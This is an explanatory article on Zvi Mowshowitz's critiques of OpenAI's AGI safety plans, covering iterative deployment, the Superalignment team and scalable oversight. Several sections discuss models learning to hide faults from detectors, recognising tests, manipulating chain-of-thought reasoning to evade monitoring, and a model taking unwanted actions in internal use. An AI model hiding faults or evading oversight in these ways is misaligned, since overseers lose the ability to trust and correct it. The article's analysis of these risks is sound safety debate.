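# Zvi Mowshowitz's critiques of OpenAI's AGI safety plans

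## Mowshowitz, OpenAI and the documents in dispute

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covers artificial intelligence. OpenAI is the company that makes ChatGPT. Since February 2023 OpenAI has published a series of documents on how it plans to build very powerful AI safely, and Mowshowitz has answered several of them at length, in one case the day after publication. He praises something in nearly all of them, but each time he makes much the same complaint, that OpenAI's methods will probably stop working around the point where people most need them.

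### How he reads

Mowshowitz publishes a numbered weekly roundup of AI news. *AI #2*, an early issue, covers products and business first, longer-run dangers in the middle and jokes near the end. His reply to OpenAI's first big statement on AGI is one of the middle sections, "Sam Altman and OpenAI Philosophy Watch", rather than a separate post.

Mowshowitz wrote separate posts about later documents. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, his reply to a July 2023 announcement, begins with what he called "A Close Reading", in which he quoted the announcement a paragraph or two at a time and gave his verdict on each piece. He gave OpenAI's description of the problem an A+ and answered the next paragraph, which contained the actual plan, with "Oh no." He then went through other people's reactions in the same way, including those of OpenAI staff. Jan Leike, one of the new team's two leaders,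 replied in the comments by quoting Mowshowitz's sentences and answering them one at a time.

Much of Mowshowitz's commentary on these documents concerns individual word choices. He applauded OpenAI's choice of "will" over "may" in its statement that its current techniques "will not" scale to superintelligence. In *AI #2* he complained that "drastic accidents" was too soft a phrase for the possibility that everyone dies. Two years later, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he made the same complaint about "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" and would have preferred "extinction".

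Mowshowitz tends to give two marks, one for how good a document is if the reader accepts OpenAI's general approach and one for the approach itself. Quoting only one of them can make him sound like an admirer or an enemy. In July 2023 he gave the announcement "very high marks" on the first count while remaining "deeply, deeply skeptical" on the second. In 2025 he again called a document strong given assumptions that he went on to reject.

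Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's plans as an open critic of the company. In *AI #2* he described Elon Musk's part in founding OpenAI as perhaps the worst thing a person worried about AI could have done, and he accused the company of speeding up AI development in damaging ways. In the same section he wrote that things could be "so, so much worse", since OpenAI at least understood how high the stakes were. He also gives credit for publishing, and said of Leike's earlier writing on alignment that he would much rather someone with such views wrote them down than kept quiet.

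### The terms

OpenAI states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. AGI here means an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. In 2023 OpenAI described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", but by 2025 it described the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. Mowshowitz agrees that there is no clear line between AGI and what comes before it. Superintelligence means an AI system much more capable than any human, and OpenAI chose that word in July 2023 to mark a level well above AGI.

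Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. OpenAI's 2025 definition of a misaligned system mentions human values, instructions, goals and intent together. Mowshowitz objected that this leaves the practical meaning unclear, because an AI can follow an instruction exactly and still cause something terrible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later distinguished goal alignment, which is whether the AI tries to do the task it is given, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to good principles in situations its training never covered. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run.

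Capabilities are what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it is inclined to do, and capabilities research tries to increase them. Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. More compute generally yields a more capable model, so a company that promises compute to a safety team is promising something the rest of the company also wants.

### The documents in date order

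- On 24 February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which argued for releasing successively stronger systems so that society could adjust by degrees.
- On 5 July 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) a team that would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, using 20% of the compute the company had secured so far (a share the team never came close to getting, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024)).
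- In December 2023 OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules linking measured dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, which it revised on 15 April 2025 with what *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described as a sharper focus on specific risks.
- In 2025 OpenAI set out five safety principles in *How we think about safety and alignment*, along with its belief that AI progress is continuous.
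- On 8 June 2026 Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, named an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals and guessed that AI might be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028.
- On 6 September 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer.
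- On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, in a post that the blogger Manton Reece quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (2026).

Unlike the other documents, the Preparedness Framework contains rules that outsiders can check against OpenAI's later conduct. The first version graded each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and the second kept only High and Critical. Mowshowitz conceded in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower grades may not have triggered any action, but he still missed them because they had given people a scale for thinking about how dangerous a model was.

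Pachocki's essay is the major 2026 statement that Mowshowitz answered. Mowshowitz's reply, *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, came out on 7 September 2026. It restates the essay as sixteen points in his own words before quoting it. Mowshowitz thought the essay was probably the best account of the situation that anyone inside a major lab had written, but he rejected its central plan.

### His view of the risk

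Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the Superalignment announcement on the grounds that nobody "solves" safety for turbojets or rockets, and that engineers make them reliable through continual refinement. Mowshowitz granted that this was a good point but objected to applying it to a system that is already dangerous when the refining starts. He contrasted AGI with Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023: "Sydney can be misaligned and have it be fine. An AGI can't." Engineers can study a crashed rocket and fix the design, but a sufficiently capable misaligned AI system may leave nobody able to correct the mistake, because people have died or lost control of events.

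Mowshowitz thinks that practice on weak systems teaches the wrong lessons, or at least lessons that stop applying as models get stronger. Suppose developers build tools to detect bad behaviour and train the model until the tools find none. This removes the problems the tools can detect, but it also favours problems that appear in forms the tools miss. With a weak model, there may be few such problems. A stronger model has more ways of reaching a result, including ways its developers did not think of, and it may be able to tell a test from real use.

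Mowshowitz gave the example of Constitutional AI, a method developed by the rival lab Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. He expected it to work only while the model is capable enough to carry out the procedure but not yet capable enough to get around it. Good results in that range would be very little evidence of how the method would perform on more capable models. By 2025 he was using the term "phase change" for a point at which earlier precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat. He thought safety methods would probably fail at about the same time as failures became far more dangerous, because the same growth in capability drives both.

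In 2023 this argument rested almost entirely on reasoning rather than evidence, and Mowshowitz said he did not expect ChatGPT, Sydney or GPT-4 to cross any such threshold. OpenAI has since provided some evidence for part of it. The company's main way of checking on its models has been to read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reported in September 2026 that OpenAI could rely on this less and less, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning process and can do more without writing anything out. This fits Mowshowitz's general prediction that safety methods would become less effective as models became more capable. It doesn't show that the decline will be sudden or that the resulting errors will be impossible to fix.

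OpenAI accepts part of this picture. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential, and that it wanted to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". Leike and Sutskever wrote in the Superalignment announcement that humans will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

OpenAI expects capability to grow in fairly continuous steps, so it considers what it learns from the current system the best preparation for the next one. It therefore counts releasing a model as a contribution to safety, whereas Mowshowitz sees a habit that the company will find hard to break once a model is too dangerous to release.

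Mowshowitz considers alignment necessary but not sufficient for very capable systems, because people could still hand over control to well-behaved AI through a series of convenient decisions.

### What he wants a safety plan to contain

The nearest thing to a checklist in these posts is Mowshowitz's answer to a question meant for Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. Leahy had dismissed the Superalignment plan in July 2023, and Julian Hazell asked him what OpenAI could feasibly do to raise his opinion of it. Leahy wanted time to think, but Mowshowitz answered for himself, saying that he had already moved in OpenAI's favour and listing what would have moved him further.

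Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to write down the reasons its approach would fail, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had done in "List of Lethalities" for attempts to control a superintelligence. He thought OpenAI's version could be shorter and less technical, but that it should admit that the first step of the plan looked suspiciously like building an AGI and explain how the team would deal with each problem. He also asked for signs of a security mindset, the habit of assuming that a system will fail in ways its designers did not foresee. Finally, he wanted OpenAI to describe what a finished solution would look like and give reasons to think one is possible.

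That last request may be too much. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and was at least as sceptical of the plan as Mowshowitz, pointed out that the hard parts of alignment are the ones nobody can yet describe briefly. He compared the request to asking Einstein for a blog post about relativity before Einstein had come up with the theory. Habryka did think OpenAI could have admitted how difficult it would be to tell whether it had succeeded, which is a much smaller request.

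OpenAI had the most to offer on how it would notice failure. When Yudkowsky asked how the team would know it was failing, Leike said it would measure progress on each part of its research programme, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and watch how fast the technology was moving. Mowshowitz accepted the comparison between the speed of capabilities and the speed of alignment. But for the reasons above, he called it "fatal" to use the alignment of a current model as the yardstick for superintelligence. A footnote to the announcement set a stricter test, counting the problem as solved only if the evidence convinced the machine learning and safety community. Outside judges have less reason than the team to favour that conclusion, though they could also be wrong.

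The same footnote is much vaguer about what would follow a failure. If OpenAI lacked very high confidence in its solutions, it hoped its findings would let it and others "plan appropriately". Mowshowitz wanted either a plan to keep the project from turning into capabilities research or a clear statement that, if the project did not provably work, capabilities work would have to be constrained soon afterwards. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller went further, demanding a binding commitment to abandon capabilities research if the four years ran out. Mowshowitz said he would welcome a commitment to halt beyond some threshold, but he worried that a company that badly wanted to continue might persuade itself that its safety team had succeeded, and that a binding pledge to stop would make this easier.

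Mowshowitz seems to fear self-deception more than anything else in a safety plan. He wrote that he would happily take a 0.1% chance of success if the other 99.9% brought common knowledge that the project had failed, along with a good record of what does not work. Sherjil Ozair, an AI researcher, had described Sutskever as relentlessly optimistic and argued that hard things take a degree of irrationality. Mowshowitz replied that he had founded several businesses, knowing each time that the odds were overwhelmingly against him, and that he saw no reason why this had to involve false beliefs.

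His demands later became more practical. In 2025 Mowshowitz asked what OpenAI would do when competition pushed people to remove the human checks it was designing into its products. In September 2026 Pachocki described a new model, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, and Mowshowitz asked for a statement precise enough to check, such as 50% less misaligned behaviour on typical tasks. He also suggested that OpenAI turn its talk of slowing down into firm commitments under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

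## Gradual release and human control

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman defended iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing increasingly powerful models and learning from their use. He thought the world would cope better with AGI if it arrived gradually, because people and institutions would have time to see what the systems do, adjust the economy and write regulations while the stakes were fairly low. He also thought that planning without practical experience was very difficult, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. A company that releases a model and watches what happens can correct its mistakes while they are small, and it should face fewer situations where it has only one chance to get things right.

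As first published, the post also contained an argument about timing. Many at OpenAI thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and for progress after it to be slow. Their reason was the risk of a "compute overhang". If the world delayed AGI for ten years while chips kept getting cheaper, the first AGI could spread at once onto a huge stock of cheap hardware, and its abilities might jump. An AGI built early would already be limited by the available hardware, so it would improve more slowly and people would have more time to study it. Altman also thought companies would coordinate more easily if AGI came soon.

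He did say that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. One of the dangers he listed was "accelerating an unsafe race".

### Three objections and some praise

In *AI #2*, Mowshowitz's first objection to gradual release was that each release brings AGI closer and intensifies the race between companies. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "in complete denial" about how much it had already done this. His second objection was that a company releasing models gradually picks safety methods because they work on weak models, and most of those methods will fail on strong ones.

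In his third objection, Mowshowitz uses Altman's own argument against him. A company that keeps releasing stronger models and connecting them to the internet will eventually release one that is dangerous if its safety methods fail. Mowshowitz expects the methods to fail at exactly that point, and he thinks the company probably won't notice right away that it has used up its one chance. This is the most worrying of the three objections but also the most speculative, because it requires a threshold that is both decisive and hard to see. If smaller failures give warning first, gradual release is a good way to find them.

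Even so, Mowshowitz wrote that the statement exceeded his expectations. He was glad that Altman said outright that humanity should flourish, and he read the "one shot" passage as an admission that some mistakes with AGI allow no recovery. Altman also pledged to operate as if the risks are existential and promised more caution than many users would like, in a passage Mowshowitz called "very clear and excellent". Mowshowitz also gave OpenAI some credit for no longer publishing everything and for being at least somewhat careful with its models.

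Mowshowitz found the phrase "drastic accidents" too soft. Altman used it in his introduction, listing it between misuse and societal disruption. Mowshowitz associated this language with AI ethics, a field that mostly studies harms such as bias, but he granted that Altman did much better further down. OpenAI's later *AI progress and recommendations* uses stronger words, calling the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic".

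### Review before training

Altman wanted independent auditors to examine new systems before release, and said it might "at some point" be important to get outside review before training them. Mowshowitz thought the difference was crucial. Once a company has trained a dangerous AGI, he argued, it is probably too late to have it evaluated, because the evaluation itself is "far too much of an information channel". Evaluators have to run the system and read its output, and a system that can manipulate people or break into computers could do so through that contact. A reviewer who rejects the plan before training prevents the system from being created.

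The drawback of a review before training is that reviewers have no model to examine. They would have to judge from the planned amount of compute, the behaviour of smaller models and the developer's safety plan. For most risks, such as a model giving criminals useful advice, they would learn far more by reviewing the model after training. Mowshowitz's argument applies to systems that are dangerous to test, and nobody can be sure beforehand which those are. That seems a good reason to want both reviews, but Altman gave no date or trigger for the earlier one.

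### The oil company

Shortly after Mowshowitz drafted his reply, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared Altman's post to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil says that preventing climate change is its core value and promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change "starts to be a real threat". Alexander suggested that an environmentalist would be touched but then wonder why the company was still pumping oil. Mowshowitz quoted the passage at length and called it "fully compatible" with his own view.

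Alexander himself raised the objection that an AI company could reasonably wait to be careful, because a chatbot may do almost no harm until AI reaches a dangerous level, whereas every bit of warming does some. He answered that even harmless chatbots reduce the time left for alignment research. The forecasting site Metaculus had recently moved its estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected that this was an overreaction, but if the new estimate was right, the time left had fallen from twenty years to eight.

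He also pointed out that Altman's argument for adjusting gradually doesn't support releasing models as fast as possible. A company that took it seriously would release one model, then wait to release the next until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

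Alexander then guessed at the better arguments OpenAI might have in mind. A careful lab two years ahead of its rivals could use that lead only once. Alignment researchers would learn more from two extra years with nearly dangerous systems than with chatbots, so the lab should hurry now and slow down later. Fast research now might also use up the easy improvements in algorithms, so that later progress would depend on buying more hardware, which is slow and hard to hide. And if AI is going to cause a frightening but limited accident, it would be better for this to happen years before superintelligence than months before.

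Alexander was sceptical of all three arguments. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, so OpenAI had little lead to use. The alignment researchers he had spoken to already had plenty to study. The plan also relied on companies showing restraint later, when they would have more to lose by it, even though they were racing now. Mowshowitz similarly predicted that OpenAI and Microsoft would race ahead and worry mostly about the kinds of problems already seen in ChatGPT and Sydney. Alexander ended more warmly, hoping that the document would turn OpenAI from a "safety laggard" into a model for other labs.

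### GPT-2 and continuous progress

By 2025 OpenAI was defending iterative deployment by arguing that AI progress is continuous, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it reasoned that if AGI arrived in one sudden jump, developers could only practice for it by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous. As an example of this older thinking, OpenAI gave its 2019 decision to hold back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared malicious uses.

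Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI draws the wrong lesson from GPT-2. The model was a big step up in capability, and no one knew what would happen. People were demanding that OpenAI publish the full model immediately, which would have let anyone copy it and made it impossible to recall. Nothing happened, but OpenAI found this out while it could still switch the model off, which Mowshowitz considers the whole point of iterative deployment. He fears that OpenAI will remember only that it looked silly. He argues that because AI is improving exponentially, a company that waits to see harm before responding will respond too late, and a timely response may well look premature.

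GPT-2 alone can't settle this, because sensible precautions also often turn out to be unnecessary. The two readings may also be closer than they seem. The version of the passage that Mowshowitz quoted said OpenAI "didn't release the model", and the current version says it "initially" didn't.

Mowshowitz agreed with OpenAI that releasing the models of 2025 was helpful on balance, given proper precautions. In his view, however, iterative deployment is primarily a business decision for OpenAI, as it is for every other lab, and it is "essentially a coincidence" that safety considerations currently favour it too. If they stop favouring it, the business reasons will remain.

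Mowshowitz also agrees that AI won't go from useless to self-improving overnight, but he thinks steady growth in ability can have sudden effects. One of his examples is the "o-ring" argument, which economists named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If AI can do nine of a job's ten steps, the job still needs a person and moves at a human pace. When AI learns the tenth step, its ability has grown only slightly, but the job no longer needs a person or has to move at a human pace.

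Mowshowitz listed GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as evidence that jumps have already happened. These are decent examples of new abilities appearing quickly. But they are weak evidence for the phase changes he fears most, in which safety methods stop working, because OpenAI released them all without a disaster. He said himself that the most important phase changes are still to come.

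Mowshowitz would support the policy of gradual release only if OpenAI also used it to help "figure out when to stop". OpenAI did write that a model's risks might one day outweigh its benefits. In that case, it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release things the AI had made instead of the AI itself. OpenAI pointed to its Preparedness Framework for deciding when to apply these restrictions. Mowshowitz added that a company can reasonably be much bolder with a model it keeps on its own servers, because it can still withdraw it.

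None of this addresses his original complaint about the race. OpenAI had written that people judged the release of ChatGPT according to whether they expected progress to be continuous. Mowshowitz replied that the release's main effects had little to do with continuity. The release set off a surge of investment in language models, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. A release can also help rivals copy a model, and it gets everyone used to releasing models as soon as they are ready.

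### Mere tools and economic normal

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's 2025 document also depended on two unstated assumptions. One, which he called "mere tool", is that humans will keep directing AI systems and the systems will keep doing what they are told, so plans for the future don't have to treat AIs as independent actors. He accepted that this was possible in theory but called it "Obvious Nonsense" as a long-term outlook. He argued that people will give a tool a goal if it has none, and will turn it into an agent because agents are more useful.

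OpenAI discussed systems that might copy themselves, work together or adapt their own objectives. It proposed remote monitoring, secure containment and reliable fail-safes so that people could step in and shut such systems down. These measures don't address Mowshowitz's worry that people will stop wanting to intervene.

Mowshowitz uses "economic normal" to mean the assumption that ordinary economic life survives. Under this assumption, savings keep their value, people keep their basic rights, and air, water and sunlight stay available and affordable. OpenAI expected the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. Mowshowitz answered that the 1500s were economically normal too, since people owned things, traded them and could protect themselves with wealth. He said he didn't consider these assumptions safe, but he gave little direct argument against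 them, so most of the support has to come from his argument about competition.

He saw both assumptions in OpenAI's list of what can go wrong: human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. He granted that these categories technically cover everything, since either a person does something bad on purpose, an AI does something bad that nobody intended, or bad things happen without anyone doing anything directly bad. But he objected to what OpenAI put in them.

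OpenAI defined misuse as applying AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values, and many of its examples concerned speech, such as censorship and personalised propaganda. Mowshowitz pointed out that if someone uses AI to build a new virus, it hardly matters whether they broke the law. He also expected a lot of harm from uses that nobody would call misuse but that have bad side effects on a huge scale. OpenAI's example of misalignment was an AI that acts on behalf of its user with unintended results, whereas Mowshowitz worried about an AI that no longer has a user in any meaningful sense. Under disruption, OpenAI listed inequality, social tension and authoritarian countries pulling ahead, all cases in which some humans are still in charge.

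Mowshowitz thought OpenAI should have added, or at least highlighted, the danger that people will hand over control because each of them has a good reason to. For example, a company might have an employee approve every decision its AI makes. Even if the AI is perfectly aligned and nobody misuses it, the employee will overrule it less often as it improves, and eventually will usually be wrong to do so. The approvals then slow the company down and make its results worse. When a competitor drops them and starts winning customers, the first company drops them too. The same thing happens in other industries and in government. The AIs did what their owners wanted at every step, but people no longer make the important decisions, and anyone who tries to take back control alone will fall behind. One of Mowshowitz's readers gave automated stock trading as an existing example.

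### Is an obedient agent a tool?

Mowshowitz returned to this argument around May 2026 in *What Is Anthropic?*, after OpenAI had begun to present its AI as a tool, in contrast to Anthropic's more opinionated Claude. "Tool AI" originally meant a system without goals of its own that does only specific, limited tasks. He wrote that OpenAI's coding agent Codex already didn't fit that definition. He also predicted that people who started with an AI that defers to them would end up deferring to the AI, because they would get better results by doing so.

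A commenter who is evidently Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on OpenAI's alignment team, replied that an agent can still be a tool of the person it works for. He compared a good AI to a judge who uses common sense and moral judgement to interpret the law but doesn't make new law. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak (2025) had already said he believed AIs could be built to follow the words and intent of their instructions. He added that even this would not guarantee that AI has a positive impact.

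Barak and Mowshowitz use the word somewhat differently, since Barak means an AI that obeys and Mowshowitz means one that does only limited tasks. Barak's definition shows that an AI can be very capable and still follow orders. It doesn't address the problem in the example of the imaginary company, where the AI followed orders the whole time.

Barak comes closer to answering that problem in a comment not addressed to Mowshowitz. He argues that how much independence AI gets is a choice. Handing over control might make sense if humanity's goal were to produce as much energy as possible, but "we don't have to make it our goal". That would be a good answer if humanity made the choice together, but in Mowshowitz's story each company and government chooses separately, and the ones that choose human control lose ground.

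To answer Mowshowitz, OpenAI would need to show either that human checks will stay useful as AI improves or that some rule can force competitors to keep them. Mowshowitz would need to show that such rules are likely to fail. Societies already require human approval in some cases where it slows things down, such as a doctor's signature on a prescription. He can fairly reply that the burden of such rules will grow as AI gets better, but he hasn't shown that it will become too great. He and OpenAI agree that the answer will take complex coordination, but he thinks coordination on that scale "might be borderline impossible".

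Readers of the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's 2025 reply argued about whether AI would have to be kept a tool forever. One suggested that a fairly small group of leading developers could keep it a tool temporarily, until tool AI had helped make other kinds of AI safe. Another answered that a complete pause would be easier to maintain because violations would be more obvious. The first agreed but thought a pause would have to last longer. Their exchange makes Mowshowitz's case against OpenAI look a bit less decisive, since he was objecting to the idea that AI can stay a tool indefinitely.

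### Iterative deployment in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of an unreleased model after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not caught. The company restored limited access after adding safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

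Mowshowitz praised the pause and the candid report in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), and he agreed that early warnings are the biggest advantage of iterative deployment. But he thought OpenAI had mostly got better at catching the model's bad behaviour without removing its tendency to behave badly. He wrote that iterative deployment can work if a company uses it to find the underlying problem, but that a company that only patches each new symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI said it had also improved the model's alignment, partly by training it to remember its instructions over long tasks, but Mowshowitz doubted that forgetting had been the real problem.

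The episode counts somewhat against Mowshowitz's 2023 prediction that a company would probably not notice trouble right away, since OpenAI noticed and stopped. Mowshowitz said this happened because developers had been "absurdly lucky" that models gave themselves away so readily. The episode also supports his point about the timing of outside review, because the trouble began before there was any release to review.

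OpenAI's position on AI as a tool has shifted. As late as June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". In September, Pachocki warned that although people may be used to thinking of AI as tools, "some agents will be pursuing their own objectives". Mowshowitz replied that he hoped the tool messaging was "now dead at OpenAI". Pachocki was mainly discussing agents that someone trains for malicious purposes, so he conceded less than Mowshowitz's reaction suggests. Pachocki came closer to Mowshowitz's concerns when he wrote about preserving human agency in a world where AI could do most tasks.

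Pachocki also gave an example of the competitive pressure that Mowshowitz had described. He didn't think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research, especially in the short term. But OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because it believed this was "the only way to remain at the frontier".

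## Using AI to align stronger AI

In 2023 companies mostly aligned chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, so OpenAI didn't expect it to scale to superintelligence. The company proposed having AI do much of the research on what should replace it.

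### The plan

OpenAI's first goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI that could do the alignment team's work. OpenAI would then use vast amounts of compute to scale up that work and align superintelligence in stages.

The team needed to trust this researcher, so it planned to begin with training. Other AI systems would help people grade work they couldn't follow on their own, for instance by pointing out mistakes. OpenAI called this scalable oversight. The team also wanted to understand how a model trained on tasks people can check will behave on tasks they can't. To validate the result, it would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose and see whether its methods caught them.

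Leike said on the AXRP podcast (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023) that the four-year goal had a deadline of mid-2027. He especially wanted to hire machine learning researchers who had done little alignment work.

Mowshowitz liked a lot of this. He thought the pledge of 20% of OpenAI's compute was "far in excess of anyone's expectations", and he was glad that the team expected to change its research priorities as it learned. He also took the team's promise to share results with other labs as a strong sign that it wasn't just doing commercial work and calling it alignment. If someone asked OpenAI hard questions, got good answers and decided to join, he would probably think they had chosen well.

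Mowshowitz doubted the approach, in which OpenAI would work on relatively easy problems in the hope that this would help with the hard ones. He granted that this makes sense if the easy problems are holding up progress on the hard ones, which he thought was plausible.

### Building the researcher or aligning it

Mowshowitz mainly objected that the plan's first step seemed to be building an AGI. Alignment research takes broad skills and knowledge, so an AI that can do it can probably also do research on making AI more capable. OpenAI would then face many of the dangers before getting the help it wanted with them.

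Leike replied that the team was not trying to teach AI to do machine learning research. He expected others to automate that research anyway, and he wanted alignment methods to be ready for the first system that could do it. In *AI #21*, Mowshowitz called Leike's reply the best and most important comment his blog had ever had, and this point a "huge positive update". Nearly everyone he knew had thought the team was at least partly trying to build the AI researcher itself.

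The mistake was easy to make, since OpenAI had written that its goal was to "build" an automated alignment researcher. In the AXRP interview, released later that month, Leike again described the plan as "training" one. His clarification applied only to his team and left the rest of OpenAI free to build the researcher. Leike had made the same point about automation being inevitable in a 2022 essay on why he was optimistic. Mowshowitz had replied that this was an argument for "deep pessimism", because people would use such work to speed up capabilities as soon as they could.

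Mowshowitz also thought "human-level" was a very narrow target, because a system below it would be of little use and one above it would be too hard to align. Leike answered that AI was moving fairly slowly through the human range. He put GPT-4 at about the level of a well-read undergraduate, better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, and he expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research without being far beyond humans. Mowshowitz thought GPT-4 looked human mainly because it had learned to imitate humans, and he considered its overall intelligence well below human level. He expected AI to remove some bottlenecks in research and leave others to people. He thought that by the time an AI had no important bottlenecks left, it might be far above human level overall.

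Leike argued that the window should be enough. If the smartest humans can work out how to align something much smarter than themselves, an equally smart AI should be able to do it too. If they can't, no plan that depends on humans will work either. He concluded that the team only has to align something about as smart as its own members. Mowshowitz replied that an AI able to do everything a human researcher does, with the superhuman speed and memory that AI already has, would be smarter than the people who had to align it.

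Leike later moved to Anthropic but kept this view. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing, because alignment research is their own field. That may well be true of each piece of work, but Mowshowitz's objection has more force if thousands of copies produce research faster than anyone can read it.

### Errors that build up

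Mowshowitz compared the later stages of the plan to a game of telephone. If A aligns B, B aligns C and C aligns D, each system passes on its flaws, and at every step the less capable system is in charge of the more capable one. OpenAI seemed to think "good enough" alignment would suffice for human-level AI, but he didn't see how anyone could recover what was lost in earlier steps.

Leike answered that B doesn't have to align anything. Suppose people train a model with RLHF, and the model suggests a change to RLHF that makes models invent fewer facts. They can then go back and retrain the same model with the improved method, taking an idea from the first version but none of its flaws. To argue that the plan isn't circular, Leike also compared it to writing the first compiler, a program that turns human-readable code into machine instructions. Programmers wrote a very simple one by hand and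 used it to build better ones.

Mowshowitz called the first argument a "great point" and agreed that this version might be safe. But if people apply each new technique themselves, they will eventually have to align a system much smarter than they are, using methods they may not understand. The chain at least keeps the gap small at each step. On compilers, he pointed out that one with a hidden back door can insert the same back door into every compiler people build with it. An alignment technique from a flawed model could have a similar problem, so Leike's answer works best for techniques that people can check.

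### Faults that models learn to hide

Mowshowitz applied his warning about training against detectors to the team's automated searches for bad behaviour. Leike agreed that models can learn to hide faults this way but said that whether they do depends on how much pressure developers apply. He noted that researchers had for years chosen image-recognition models by their scores on the same ImageNet test, and that the test was still useful even though some information about it had leaked into the models.

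He suggested measuring the leak in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A team leaks a lot if it trains a new model every day and keeps whatever settings please the people examining the model's internals. If it can submit only one model a week and gets back only a pass or a fail, it leaks at most 52 bits a year, which gives a training process little to exploit.

In *AI #21*, Mowshowitz called Leike's reasoning "exactly the right way to think about this", but noted that the limit on leaked information holds only if the examiners answer yes or no. Engineers whose model has just failed will want to know why, and a detailed answer can leak far more than one bit. Leike showed that a disciplined team could keep the leak small, but Mowshowitz doubted that a team under pressure would keep to yes-or-no answers.

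Leike and Mowshowitz came closer to agreeing about models that the team makes misaligned on purpose. Leike asked whether AI should have an advantage at finding faults that researchers had planted. Mowshowitz thought it mostly would, because the researchers can tell it what to look for. He was more worried about faults nobody had thought of and variations on known faults that happen to get past the detector. He thought humans were unusually good at noticing when something is slightly off.

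### Whether GPT-5 could show progress

Mowshowitz had called it fatal to treat the alignment of GPT-5 as a sign of progress. Leike defended the practice, replying that methods for aligning a human-level AI researcher have to start working on less capable systems, and that GPT-5 was a good place to look. He said the team needed evidence from real systems.

Mowshowitz thought this was close to the central question. He guessed that if GPT-5 was no more dangerous than GPT-4, the hard parts of aligning a human-level researcher mostly wouldn't show up in it. Work on GPT-5 can still help rule out methods, since one that fails there is unlikely to work on a stronger model, but success there is much weaker evidence that a method will keep working.

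Pachocki described a related difficulty in his September 2026 essay for OpenAI. He wrote that future AIs must keep human values whether or not they believe humans are supervising them. Good behaviour in a test can't fully establish this if the model may have detected the test.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Scalable oversight depends on the idea that evaluating work is easier than generating it. Leike defended this idea in his 2022 essay. Mathematicians generally believe that some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. People can tell who won a game they couldn't have won themselves, and they judge products they couldn't make and employees whose jobs they couldn't do. Reviewing a paper takes far less time than doing the research.

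Mowshowitz was not convinced that judging work is generally easier than producing it. The mathematical case requires a precisely stated problem with a definite right answer. In chess, judging a position and choosing a move are nearly the same skill, since a player who could judge every position perfectly could pick the move that led to the best one. He thought it was probably easier to build Twitter than to work out what Twitter does to society. Much of the time spent on a paper goes to writing and paperwork, which has nothing to do with how hard the ideas are to judge.

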